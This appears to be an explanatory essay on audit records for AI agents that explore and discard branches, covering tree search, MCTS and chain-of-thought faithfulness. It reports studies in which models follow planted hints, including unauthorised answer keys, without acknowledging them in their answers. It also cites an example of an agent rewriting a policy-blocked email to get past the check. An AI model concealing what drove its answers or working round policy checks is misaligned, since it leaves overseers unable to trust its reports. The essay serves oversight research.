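# What belongs in the audit record when an AI agent explores and discards many lines of reasoning

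## What an audit record is for and how an agent searches

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a code interpreter. On a hard task, an agent usually tries several lines of reasoning or action, compares them, abandons most and reports one. An audit record is the set of records an outsider can use to check a stated claim about such a run. How much of the abandoned work it should include is an open question. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that it does not specify which records settle a given claim.

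*Autoresearch* (2026), a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a small public example of such a search. It sets an agent to improve a small language model overnight. The agent edits one file of training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data. If the measurement improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour. Suppose the user stops the agent after an hour, and one of twelve edits beat the original code. The user now has a log of the experiments and one better file.

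A colleague who wants to build on that file will ask what the agent did during the hour, why it chose this edit, and whether the edit really helps or just came out best of twelve by luck.

The answers may not all be in one place. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which applies a similar loop to medical AI, instructs the agent to save each code change in git, a system that keeps the history of a set of files, before running the experiment. It also instructs the agent to keep the table of results out of git. An auditor would therefore need the git history to see the code changes and the table to see the scores.

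In *Auto-FL-Research*, Roth, Xu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) let a coding agent try up to 100 candidate methods for federated learning, in which many sites train a shared model without pooling their data. Each candidate gets a row with its score, its running time, the file it changed and a verdict of keep, discard or crash. They describe a campaign's output as "an artifact trail, not only a best score".

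### The parts of a search

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) treats each step as a node in a graph, with an edge wherever one step depends on another. A single chain of thought is a line of nodes, and a search that tries alternatives is a tree or a more complex graph.

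The Game of 24, a common test puzzle for such systems, illustrates the remaining terms. The player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. Given 4, 5, 6 and 10, one opening move multiplies 4 by 5 and leaves 20, 6 and 10. Another multiplies 6 by 10 and leaves 60, 4 and 5. Each of these is a branch, one line of reasoning or action among several that start from the same point. In many systems, a program outside the model, called the controller, compares branches using a number called the search score and decides which to extend, keep or drop. No combination of 60, 4 and 5 makes 24, so a good scoring method gives that branch a low score and the controller prunes it, meaning that it stops extending it. On the other branch, the model might add 20 and 6, find that 26 and 10 cannot make 24, and backtrack, which means returning to an earlier point to try a different branch. From 20, 6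 and 10, it can then add 20 and 10 and subtract 6 to reach 24.

A discarded branch is any branch that the agent generated but that is not on the path to the reported answer. The agent may have pruned the branch, but it may also have left a promising one half finished, for example because the controller ran out of time. If the record shows only where each branch stops, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent rejected a branch or never finished exploring it.

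### Four ways of searching

The Game of 24 example assumed a controller that builds a tree. In Besta and colleagues' scheme, one component generates a fixed number of next steps from a given node, another scores them, and a search algorithm sets the order in which the tree grows. The scores may come from a language model or from people. In a graph, a step can also have several parents, so the system can merge partial solutions instead of choosing between them. Every branch passes through the controller, so the controller can record each one with its score and what happened to it, if the engineer builds it to do so.

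A model can also search inside one long chain of thought, by trying an idea, writing something like "Wait, that's wrong", and starting again. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts a passage as backtracking when the reasoning explicitly revises or abandons an earlier hypothesis and changes direction, but not when it only compares two workable paths. The abandoned attempts sit in the same text as the successful one, usually without search scores, and a reader has to infer where one branch ends and the next begins. The text may also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not fully report what caused the answer.

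In parallel search, many attempts run side by side. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) defines the pure form as one in which each path starts at the beginning, proceeds without further branching and joins the others only at the end. To get one final answer, the system may take a majority vote, weight the answers by the model's confidence, or have another model score them, according to *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026). How useful a discarded branch is to an auditor depends on the method. Under a vote, the losing answers are part of the reason the winner won, because they were included in the count.

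Whole agents can also run in parallel. In September 2026 OpenAI set separate groups of agents on different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Some tried to find a proof and others a disproof. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents working at once. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's figures of 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) of output for that effort. Because the agents exchanged messages, their attempts were not independent in the way the textbook definition requires, and an idea in the successful line of work may have started in one that failed.

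Finally, the search may happen in the model's internal activity and never become text. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes internal states that hold several reasoning paths at once. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same layers before it answers. They read off its preferred answer after every pass. When asked what starfish are, the model first leaned towards "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm", without writing any reasoning. An ordinary log of that exchange would contain only a question and a correct answer. Cui and Ye could see the change only because the model's design makes every intermediate state readable, and they tested one small model on multiple-choice questions. Their result shows that unwritten search can occur, but not how common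 it is in larger models.

These ways of searching can be combined. For example, a controller may rank fifty parallel attempts, each of them a long chain of thought with its own false starts. It may record all fifty scores but nothing about what happened inside each attempt.

### Logs, explanations and audit records

A log is whatever a system writes down as it runs. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives "a chronological record of system activities" as one definition of *audit log*, and almost any log would meet it. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, expects more. A reviewer must be able to verify an audit trail independently and use it to reconstruct a transaction from beginning to end. Independent verification is difficult with agents. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes autoresearch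 as a process in which the agent that runs the experiments also records their outcomes.

An explanation is an account of why something happened, and an agent will give one on request. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who leaves an agent to investigate a question overnight and returns to 12 hypotheses, 46 experiments and 166 reports. The agent has also cut six families of models down to two and adopted a scoring threshold that threw out partially correct answers. The researcher can ask for a summary, but it helps most when they already know what to look for, and few people would think to ask about a threshold they didn't know existed. The summary may also be false. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends treating an agent's own narrative as a claim to test against the records, which seems right in any field.

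A set of records is an audit record because of its relation to a claim. Zhao holds that a claim is auditable only once someone has fixed four things: the policy in force, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter (including who writes them), and the rule for reaching a verdict. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval on file. That email contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete, but its status is undecidable if the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records cover every relevant email and that each email complied.

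The same asymmetry applies to a search. "The agent reported the best of everything it tried" is a claim about all the branches. One better branch refutes it, but supporting it takes some assurance that no branch is missing. If the agent's own table lists a better run than the one it reported, the table is good evidence against the agent. But the table can't establish that it is complete, because a row the agent left out would leave no trace in it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that "an audit built on self-reported logs is a narrative, not evidence," which is too strong when the log contradicts the agent's report but correct about completeness. To check completeness, the auditor needs something the agent did not write, such as the computer's record of the jobs it ran. Autoresearch's fixed schedule also helps a little. Five-minute runs should come to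 about twelve an hour, so a table with seven rows for an hour leaves time unexplained, though crashes and slow starts might be the reason.

### Four questions an audit may ask

The colleague in the autoresearch case had three questions, but the one about trust contains two. A result can be correct although the agent picked it unfairly, and a fair procedure can deliver a wrong result. That makes four questions, and they call for different records:

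1. What did the agent do?
2. Why did this branch win?
3. Did the agent select the reported result fairly?
4. Is the result correct?

To establish what an agent did, an auditor needs a record detailed enough to reconstruct its actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes tool calls, file operations, database queries and approvals in this record, and leaves out the model's internal states. It gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and sends the new version with a person's approval. If the log holds only the sent email, nobody can tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy. *Pollard* (2026), a system for controlling agents, keeps each refused action as a node in its record for a similar reason. A discarded branch matters to this question whenever it interacted with the outside world,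 because dropping the branch does not recall an email or undo a database query. An auditor of the agent's actions can usually do without a branch that consisted only of arithmetic.

An ordinary list of events may not show why a branch won. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) points out that standard records can show that one task passed its output to another without showing why the workflow took that path. For a choice made by a model, it suggests keeping the model's version, the exact input, the settings, any estimate of confidence, the decision rule and the action that followed. In a tree search, the record should also include the rival branches' scores at the moment of choice, since a score of 0.7 doesn't explain the choice unless the reader knows that the alternatives scored 0.4. These records explain the controller's decision, but it is harder to explain why the model proposed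 the branch or rated it at 0.7. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that saved states of a system do not generally allow anyone to reconstruct its reasoning later, and proposes that agents record their intentions, observations and inferences as they go. Such notes may well be useful, but they are the agent's own explanations and may not accurately describe what produced its choices.

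To judge whether a result was selected fairly, an auditor needs to know about all the attempts. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) call the selective reporting of favourable results post-hoc selection bias, and compare it to p-hacking, the practice of running analyses until one looks significant. Suppose a useless edit has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement through random variation alone. If the agent tries twelve useless edits, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The winning run looks the same whether it was the only attempt or the best of twelve, so the auditor needs the number of attempts, including crashes, along with their scores, the data behind the scores and the rule for choosing. The auditor may not need the full text of every failed attempt. Roth and colleagues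 acknowledge the risk of selection bias in their own design, where the agent sees during the search the same score that the campaign reports. They treat a campaign's best candidate as provisional and run it again from five different random starting points.

Checking that a result is correct may not require any record of the search. Some results come with a certificate, a record that a separate program can use to check them. In the Navier–Stokes case, according to figures Willison quotes, translating the proof into the language of the proof checker Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. The checker needs only the finished proof, not any of the 2.7 million messages. But a dispute over credit for the solution followed, and Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), wrote that it raised the question of whether researchers can safely use a leading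 lab's tools on unpublished work. Finding out where the ideas in a valid proof came from would require knowing what the agents had access to and what they did with it, which the proof itself can't establish.

Most tasks have no proof checker. The colleague with the autoresearch file can instead train the model again and repeat the measurement, without looking at the eleven edits that failed. But each run lasts a fixed five minutes, so a faster machine gets through more training. Karpathy warns that results from different computing platforms are not comparable, so the colleague also needs to know which machine the agent used.

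## How tree and graph search creates, scores and drops branches

A controller that builds a tree has the model propose next steps, gives each one a search score, selects which ones to continue, and expands them. It repeats this loop until it has an answer or has used up its budget. Each stage of the loop leaves different data behind, and selection may leave none.

### The loop in Tree of Thoughts

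*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and much-copied version of the loop, tested on the Game of 24 with OpenAI's GPT-4. For the earlier puzzle, the controller sends the model the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 10 and asks for possible opening moves. The reply might list several moves, including 4 × 5 and 6 × 10. The system now holds a prompt, a reply and a set of new nodes, each with a parent but no score.

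Next, the controller prompts the model to rate whether reaching 24 from each set of remaining numbers is certain, possible or impossible. It collects three ratings per node, because they vary, and combines them into one search score. A system that saves only the combined score loses any record of disagreement among the three ratings.

The controller then sorts the nodes and keeps the best five. Ordinary code does this without calling the model, so a log of prompts and replies won't record the selection. A reader has to use the later prompts to work out which nodes survived, because the controller asks for further moves only from those. These requests are the expansion step, which restarts the loop one level down. After three moves, each surviving branch has a single number left, and the controller stops and returns an answer.

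The 2023 review *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that the search involves about 70 nodes per puzzle, with four model calls per node. That is roughly 280 calls for a winning path of three moves.

On 100 Game of 24 puzzles, a single chain of thought solved 4% and the search solved 74%. Yao and colleagues also published logs of their searches, so outsiders can inspect the discarded branches. However, the Game of 24 log comes from a different run. According to a copy of the code's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the team ran the original experiment in a notebook and repeated it after the paper to produce the log. The repeat solved 69%, a difference the documentation attributes to randomness in the model's output. Readers can use the log to confirm that the method works about as well as the paper reports, but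 not to check the 74% result itself.

For crossword puzzles, Yao and colleagues searched in a different order. The controller followed the most promising branch downwards, pruned it as soon as the model rated any remaining clue impossible to fill, and backtracked to the parent. When they switched pruning off, overall performance fell, but the search came across the correct solution in four of 20 puzzles, including three that the pruned search had failed to solve within its limit of 100 steps. The unpruned search reported only one of the four solutions, because in the other three puzzles it couldn't pick out the right grid from those it had visited. One cause of the pruned search's failures was that GPT-4 did not recognise some rare words and rated correct entries as impossible.

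The controller prunes a branch because it got a bad score, which doesn't prove the branch was wrong. If the record shows the pruning but omits the rating that led to it, an auditor can't tell whether the branch was a dead end or contained a word the model failed to recognize.

### A beam search worked by hand

The Game of 24 controller used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best nodes (the beam width) at each level and drops the rest. A record that keeps only the winning path omits those dropped nodes.

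Suppose the model proposes three opening steps, A, B and C, and the beam width is two. The controller keeps A and B, drops C, and prompts the model to extend A and B by one step each.

| Node | Parent | Search score | What the controller did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | 0.62 | kept |
| B | start | 0.58 | kept |
| C | start | 0.20 | dropped |
| A1 | A | 0.60 | not reported |
| B1 | B | 0.81 | reported |

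The winning path consists of B and B1, with scores of 0.58 and 0.81. The path alone doesn't show that the controller ranked B second, behind A, or what the beam width was. With a beam width of one, the controller would have dropped B, never generated B1, and followed A instead, reporting A1 at 0.60.

When Yao and colleagues cut the beam width on the Game of 24 from five to one, the share of puzzles solved fell from 74% to 45%. So in many puzzles, the controller found a solution only because it had kept steps that did not have the top score.

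The path also doesn't show how close C came to surviving. C missed the cut by 0.38, so a small scoring error would not have changed the outcome. If C had scored 0.57, B would have beaten it by only 0.01, and another set of ratings from the same model might have reversed their order. The path from B to B1 would be the same in both cases. An auditor needs C's score to tell them apart, but not C's text.

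### Monte Carlo tree search and its selection rule

Beam search never returns to a branch it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a game-playing method that helped make the Go program AlphaGo possible, keeps branches open and decides trial by trial where to spend computing time. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides each trial into four stages. In selection, the controller walks down from the root, picking a child node at every fork. In expansion, it adds a new node at the end of that path. In simulation, it estimates how well the new node will turn out, for example by having the model continue to a final answer and checking that answer. In backpropagation, it uses the result to update each node back up the path.

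Every node on the path therefore has two running statistics, the number of trials that have passed through it and the average result of those trials. *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (2026) writes the update as

N ← N + 1, then Q ← ((N − 1) · Q + r) / N

where N is the node's visit count, Q its average value and r the new result. If a node has an average of 0.5 after four trials and the fifth returns 1, its average becomes (4 × 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.6.

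The update overwrites the old counts and averages. If a program saves its tree only once, at the end, the record will hold the final values but not the ones the program used to make each choice. An auditor needs those values to explain why the program chose as it did.

At each fork the usual selection rule, called UCT, picks the child with the highest total of

Q + c · √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the child's average value, n is the child's number of trials, N is its parent's number of trials, and c is a constant that the engineer sets. The first term favours branches that have done well. The second favours branches the controller has hardly tried, and it shrinks as n grows. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) sets c to 1.414 and gives a child with no trials an infinite total, so every child gets at least one trial.

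Take three branches after ten trials, with c = 1.4.

| Branch | Average value Q | Trials n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.23 | 1.73 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 2.12 | 2.32 |

The controller tries C next, although C has by far the lowest value. Someone who had only the values would expect A and might well suspect a fault. The visit counts explain the choice. C's 0.2 comes from a single trial, and the rule calls for another to find out whether that result was typical.

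If C's new trial returns 0, its average falls to 0.1 over two trials, the totals become 1.49 for A, 1.75 for B and 1.63 for C, and the controller moves to B. If the trial returns 1, C's average rises to 0.6, its total is 2.13, and the controller tries C again. Either way, B's total rises from 1.73 to 1.75 without a new trial of B, because the parent's count goes from ten to eleven.

An auditor also needs to know which rule the program used, since the name MCTS covers several. Zhang and colleagues add one to N inside the logarithm and a tiny constant to n, which rarely changes a choice. The PUCT rule is a larger departure. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, the total is

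Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where N is the number of trials all the children have had between them and P is the probability that the language model itself assigns to the step. Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the same values, counts and constant as before, the totals come to 1.04, 0.72 and 0.42, and the controller picks A. The same record of values and counts thus fits opposite choices, depending on a formula and a set of probabilities that a log may leave out.

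Visit counts are less reliable for text than for board games, where two routes to the same position are easy to recognise. Two branches of text can express the same idea in different words, and the controller counts them separately. Zhang and colleagues show a case from a mathematics problem in which one branch had eight visits and two newer branches had one each. One of the newer branches reworded the old one, with the same substitution and the same quadratic equation at the end, while the other took a different approach. UCT gave both newer branches the same bonus because it calculates the bonus from visit counts and does not compare the branches' content.

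They proved that in a simplified setting, where each inferior approach has m equivalent wordings, the leading term of the exploration overhead grows m-fold. They replaced the count with an estimate from a small neural network, which uses the model's internal state to give similar branches similar counts. With the trained model held fixed, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 percentage points for one small model and 2.71 for another. A count of eight means the controller visited a piece of text eight times, but it is little evidence of how thoroughly the controller explored the idea. Twenty discarded branches may contain only three approaches, so an auditor needs the text of the branches to tell how many approaches were tried.

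### Merging branches in Graph of Thoughts

In a tree search, the answer builds on a single line of ancestors. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) lets the controller merge nodes, so an answer can draw on several lines. Its main example is sorting a long list of digits, which the models of the time did badly. The controller splits the list into parts and has the model sort each part. It scores the attempts by counting errors, keeps the best attempt for each part, and has the model merge the sorted parts. On lists of 128 digits, this cut the median number of errors by about 62% compared with Tree of Thoughts, at over 31% lower cost. The percentages are mainly of historical interest because the model was GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded.

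While it runs, the controller in Graph of Thoughts (Besta et al.) maintains a Graph Reasoning State, which contains the operations carried out so far and every thought with its validity and score. That is close to what an auditor would ask for. But the framework also lets the user remove thoughts from the graph to save space in the prompt. If the program saves only the final state, the removed thoughts will be missing.

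Besta and colleagues also propose a measure of how much earlier work could have fed into a result. A thought's *volume* is the number of other thoughts that connect to it through a path of edges leading to it. In a tree of 1,000 thoughts where each has two children, a thought at the bottom has a volume of only about ten, because only its ancestors count. In their idealised graph, where all the branches merge again at the end, nearly all the other thoughts count towards the final thought's volume.

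Volume is a good measure of where the text of an answer could have come from, but it leaves out rejected attempts. In the sorting example, a rejected attempt at sorting one part has no edge to the merged list, so it adds nothing to the volume, even though the attempt that was merged was chosen because it scored better. An auditor can trace an error in the answer back to its source by following the edges. To find out why the controller chose one attempt over another, the auditor also needs the scores of the rejected attempts, which can't be reached by following edges back from the answer.

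### Which methods current agents use

Researchers still use Tree of Thoughts as a reference case, and *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) rebuilt it on the Game of 24 to test a newer system. Many current agents use the same loop, but each node is a complete program or experiment instead of a line of arithmetic, and the score comes from running it.

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) has a model rewrite scientific software, runs each version and measures its quality. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes its controller, which uses a form of PUCT. The controller computes a total for every node in the tree and expands the highest, rather than walking down from the root, so a version it passed over hundreds of steps earlier can still be expanded. On one genomics task the searches ran to 500 nodes, and a change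 that raised the score of the best method appeared at attempt 429. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses the same approach to search for models of a simulated zebrafish brain. In systems like these, every losing node remains a candidate until the search stops, so "discarded" describes only its status at that point.

Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* that three other research agents, AIDE, AIRA and AI Scientist v2, also keep explicit trees and choose nodes by score, either by taking the highest-scoring node or by using a rule such as UCT. They class AutoResearch as a linear search, which follows one line of work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names AlphaProof, a theorem prover, and rStar as systems that use MCTS for reasoning.

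Other agents replace the numerical score with comparisons. *SciNav* (2026), an agent for scientific coding, compares candidate solutions and keeps the top few. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a judge compare each new version of an agent with several existing ones, and computes a strength for each version from its wins and losses. That strength depends on which versions it was compared with, so the audit record should include the individual comparisons as well as the final ranking.

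In a third group, a language model acts as the controller. Juneja and colleagues built ARTS, in which a reasoning model reads a summary of the tree, opens the code and logs of any node it wants to inspect, and picks the node to build on. In their illustration, it chooses a node that scored 0.10 over higher-scoring ones, on the grounds that the idea was sound but the experiment had too little training time. The next node scores 0.55, the best so far. ARTS outperformed its rivals on 16 of 22 machine-learning tasks. In *Discovering Crystal Structure Prediction Algorithms with an AI Co-Scientist* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 chooses which candidate programs to extend and runs up to eight of them at once. Neither system has a formula that would explain why the model picked one candidate over another.

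Not every system uses tree search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that it helps most where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding. Studies of MCTS methods in those areas routinely report gains of 10 to 40% over generating a single answer. In open-ended writing the gains are marginal, and with a poor scoring model more search can make results worse. Zhang and colleagues add that training with tree search has often done little better than training on groups of separate attempts. Many capable systems therefore search inside one long chain of thought instead, where no controller records anything.

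### How a discarded branch can still shape the result

Discarded branches in a tree or graph search can affect the answer in several ways, even though none of their text appears in it.

A poor branch most often affects the rest of the search through its score. In the MCTS example, C's single poor trial counts towards the average of the node above it, which is (6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.53. Without C, the average would be 0.57. If a rival of that parent node stood at 0.55, C's result would put the rival ahead on value, and the controller might turn to a different part of the tree. The size of the effect depends on how the program passes values up. Wei and colleagues describe systems that take the average, which is common in mathematics, others that take the highest value, which suits code that either passes its tests or fails, and others that take the lowest, so that a chain of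 retrieved facts scores no higher than its weakest fact. In this example, taking the highest value would put the parent at 0.6, the same as without C, while taking the lowest would put it at 0.2, which is C's own score.

ERA passes visit counts up the tree, but not scores. Each new node adds one to the count of every ancestor, whatever its own score, and a higher count means a smaller bonus. A string of failed children therefore makes their parent less likely to be chosen again.

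A losing branch may also contribute its text to a later search. Aygün and colleagues took the best program from each of 11 separate searches on the genomics task and formed all 55 possible pairs. For each pair, a model described how the two methods differed, and the prompt for a new search included this description and an instruction to combine the best of both. Of the resulting hybrids, 24 beat both of their parents. Most of the programs that supplied ideas had lost to a better one, and the logs of the original searches would not show that their programs were reused. The link from parent to hybrid is in the new search's prompt, so to an auditor who had only the hybrid's tree, the search would seem to start from a fresh idea.

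Failures can also enter later prompts. *Boosting of Thoughts* (2024) adds earlier reasoning chains, with scores and comments, to the prompt for the model's next attempt. One of its examples is a failed attempt to make 24 from 3, 5, 6 and 8. The chain multiplies 5 by 6, divides by 3, multiplies by 8 and arrives at 80. Each step has a score of 0.9, and the attached comment includes the claim that 80 is "mathematically equal to 24". The model read this text before trying again, so an auditor would want to see it if the next attempt went wrong.

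ARTS, a system by Juneja and colleagues, does something similar with less text. After each experiment, it adds a short note to a memory file, such as the score or the reason for a failure, and the model can read the file whenever it chooses its next step. A variant of ARTS trains a small model on the growing search tree, with a penalty of 0.5 for an experiment that produced no valid score and 0.2 for one that scored below the starting point. Discarded branches then influence later choices through the model's weights, where a reader can't see them. An auditor would need the experiments in order and saved copies of the model between training steps.

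Independent samples, by contrast, don't affect each other's content. If a system generates 50 answers separately and reports the one with the highest score, the model wrote that answer without seeing the other 49. Those 49 affect only the final selection, through their scores or, in a majority vote, by adding to the count for some answer. The order of the answers matters only if there is a tie. To check the selection, an auditor needs the selection rule and all 50 scores, or all 50 answers if the system used a vote.

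The dependence between branches also makes tree search useful. Aygün and colleagues compared ERA, given 128 attempts, with picking the best of 128 independent programs, for five language models on two tasks. ERA did better in every case except GPT-5 on the genomics task, where a single attempt was already good enough that the method hardly mattered. The search did better because its later attempts built on earlier results. This also makes its record harder to cut down, since dropping an early failure may remove the explanation for a later choice.

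### The smallest record for recomputing the controller's choices

If the controller follows a formula, checking its choices takes far less than the full text of the search. The auditor needs enough to run the selection rule again at every step and compare the outcome with what the controller did. That comes to seven things:

- an identifier for every node, including those that crashed or failed
- the parent of each node, or all its parents if the system merges branches
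- the search scores, including the result of each trial
- the visit counts in force at each choice
- the settings, which include the selection rule and its constants, the beam width, the way values pass up the tree, the budget and the rule for choosing the final answer
- the random seeds for any draw the controller makes itself, for instance to break a tie
- the order of events

An auditor can check the beam search above with only the table's five rows and the beam width of two. They can sort the scores 0.62, 0.58 and 0.20 to confirm that A and B should survive, then confirm that B1 should win. The record doesn't need visit counts here because beam search doesn't use them.

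For the MCTS example, the auditor starts with an empty tree and goes through the events in order. After ten events, the rebuilt counts should be 6, 3 and 1, and the rule should pick C for the eleventh. If the controller picked A according to the log, then the log or the settings are wrong, or the program did not follow its own rule. The auditor can derive the counts from the sequence of trials, but they are still worth saving because a missing trial would cause a mismatch between the derived and saved counts.

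Current systems already store part of this record. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) introduces CMBEvolve, a cosmology research tool that stores each node's best score, visit count, generated content and execution output. ARTS stores each node's parent, hypothesis, code, logs, score and depth in the tree. These fields describe the nodes well, but the settings and the order of events belong to the whole run, so an engineer has to record them separately.

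The order of events is hardest to establish when several branches run at once. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, the controller collects new nodes as they finish and gives each one an easy test. Nodes that fail never get a full evaluation. Two runs with the same nodes and scores could therefore make different choices if one computer was slower. In the MCTS example, suppose the controller sends one worker to try C and has to assign a second worker before the result comes back. If the count for C is still one, the rule picks C again. But if the program raises the count when it assigns the work, C's total falls and the second worker may get a different branch. The record needs each trial's start and finish times, and the settings should state when the counts change.

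For some controllers, the audit record needs more than the seven items. The learned counts that Zhang and colleagues propose come from a network that keeps training during the search, so the same branch can get a different count later. These counts can't be derived from the list of trials, so the program has to save either the count it used at each choice or a copy of the network at that moment.

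The seeds let an auditor repeat the controller's own random draws, but they don't guarantee that the model will write the same text again.

When a language model controls the search, the audit record needs more than numbers. In ARTS, the reasoning model picks a parent node and lists several hypotheses with a probability for each, and a separate program draws one hypothesis at random. An auditor can recompute the draw from the list, the probabilities and the seed. No formula determines the choice of parent, so the auditor needs the model's version and exact input, including the memory file as it stood then and the logs the model opened. Even with these, the only account of why the model preferred a node with a score of 0.10 is the reasoning it wrote at the time.

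## What a single chain of thought reveals about its causes and abandoned attempts

When a model searches inside one long chain of thought, the text is the only account of what it tried, and it may be unfaithful. Researchers test its faithfulness by planting a known cause and checking whether the chain mentions it, or by changing part of the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

### The hint test

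A researcher can plant a cause by taking a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B and adding a hint such as "a professor believes the answer is C". If the model picks B without the hint and C with it, the hint very probably caused the change. A faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. If the chain contains only arguments for C on its merits, it gives the reader a false account of why the model chose C.

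Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that features of a prompt can bias a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, corrupted them or paraphrased them, and found that models could still reach correct answers. In those cases the chain may have been a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in the prompts of models trained to reason at length, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. These models often failed to mention the hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate of acknowledgement was as low as 25%.

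Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 exam questions, paired with six kinds of misleading hint. The hints included a professor's opinion, a supposed earlier answer by the model, and an answer key obtained without authorisation. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young then searched the chain of thought and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

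| Hint mentioned in the chain of thought | Hint mentioned in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| yes | no | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| no | yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| no | no | 1,236 | 11.8% |

An auditor who read only the answers would have found the hint mentioned in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for an auditor who also read the chains. The answer omitted the hint in 63% of the 9,222 cases where the chain mentioned it.

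The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the chain but not the answer in only 19.6% of cases. The kind of hint also mattered. When models followed the professor, they usually cited the professor in both places. When the hint came from unauthorised information, they mentioned it only in the chain in 62.7% of cases. An auditor would particularly want to know when a model used unauthorised information, and a record of answers alone would hide most of those cases.

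The 88% figure comes from keyword matching, which could make it too high or too low. The list included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a chain of several thousand words for reasons unrelated to the hint. A model may also refer to the hint in words that weren't on the list. A companion study by Young found that the choice of detection method alone can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points, so differences in measurement probably explain much of the gap between Chen and colleagues' 25% and Young's 88%.

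A chain of thought can also mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. It might note the professor's opinion, set it aside, and then argue for C on other grounds. Young therefore treats acknowledgement, which keywords can detect, as separate from faithfulness. The 10,506 cases are those in which the model gave a wrong answer that matched the hint, so they may include some that it would have got wrong without the hint.

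### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can also mislead about when the model reached its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, estimated this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with three methods, each applied at many points along the chain:

- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, predicted the final answer.
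- The researchers cut the chain off and made the model answer at once.
- A second language model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the first model had settled on.

On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start of the chain. The second model, which was given only the text, could not identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

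Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the chain grew. A gap near zero between the two rates means that the text kept pace with the internal signal. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat even on the harder questions.

Later text may still affect an answer that a probe can read early. But when the researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe was confident, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on easy questions was therefore unnecessary for reaching the answer, although it reads like deliberation.

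Backtracking was a better sign of uncertainty, since passages in which the model changed course or had a sudden realisation appeared almost only in chains where the probe also showed large shifts in confidence. Results were inconsistent, however, on whether the written change of mind and the internal shift happened at the same point. For an auditor, backtracking is therefore decent evidence that the model was unsure about a question, but much weaker evidence of when or why it changed its answer.

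### When training penalises what the log contains

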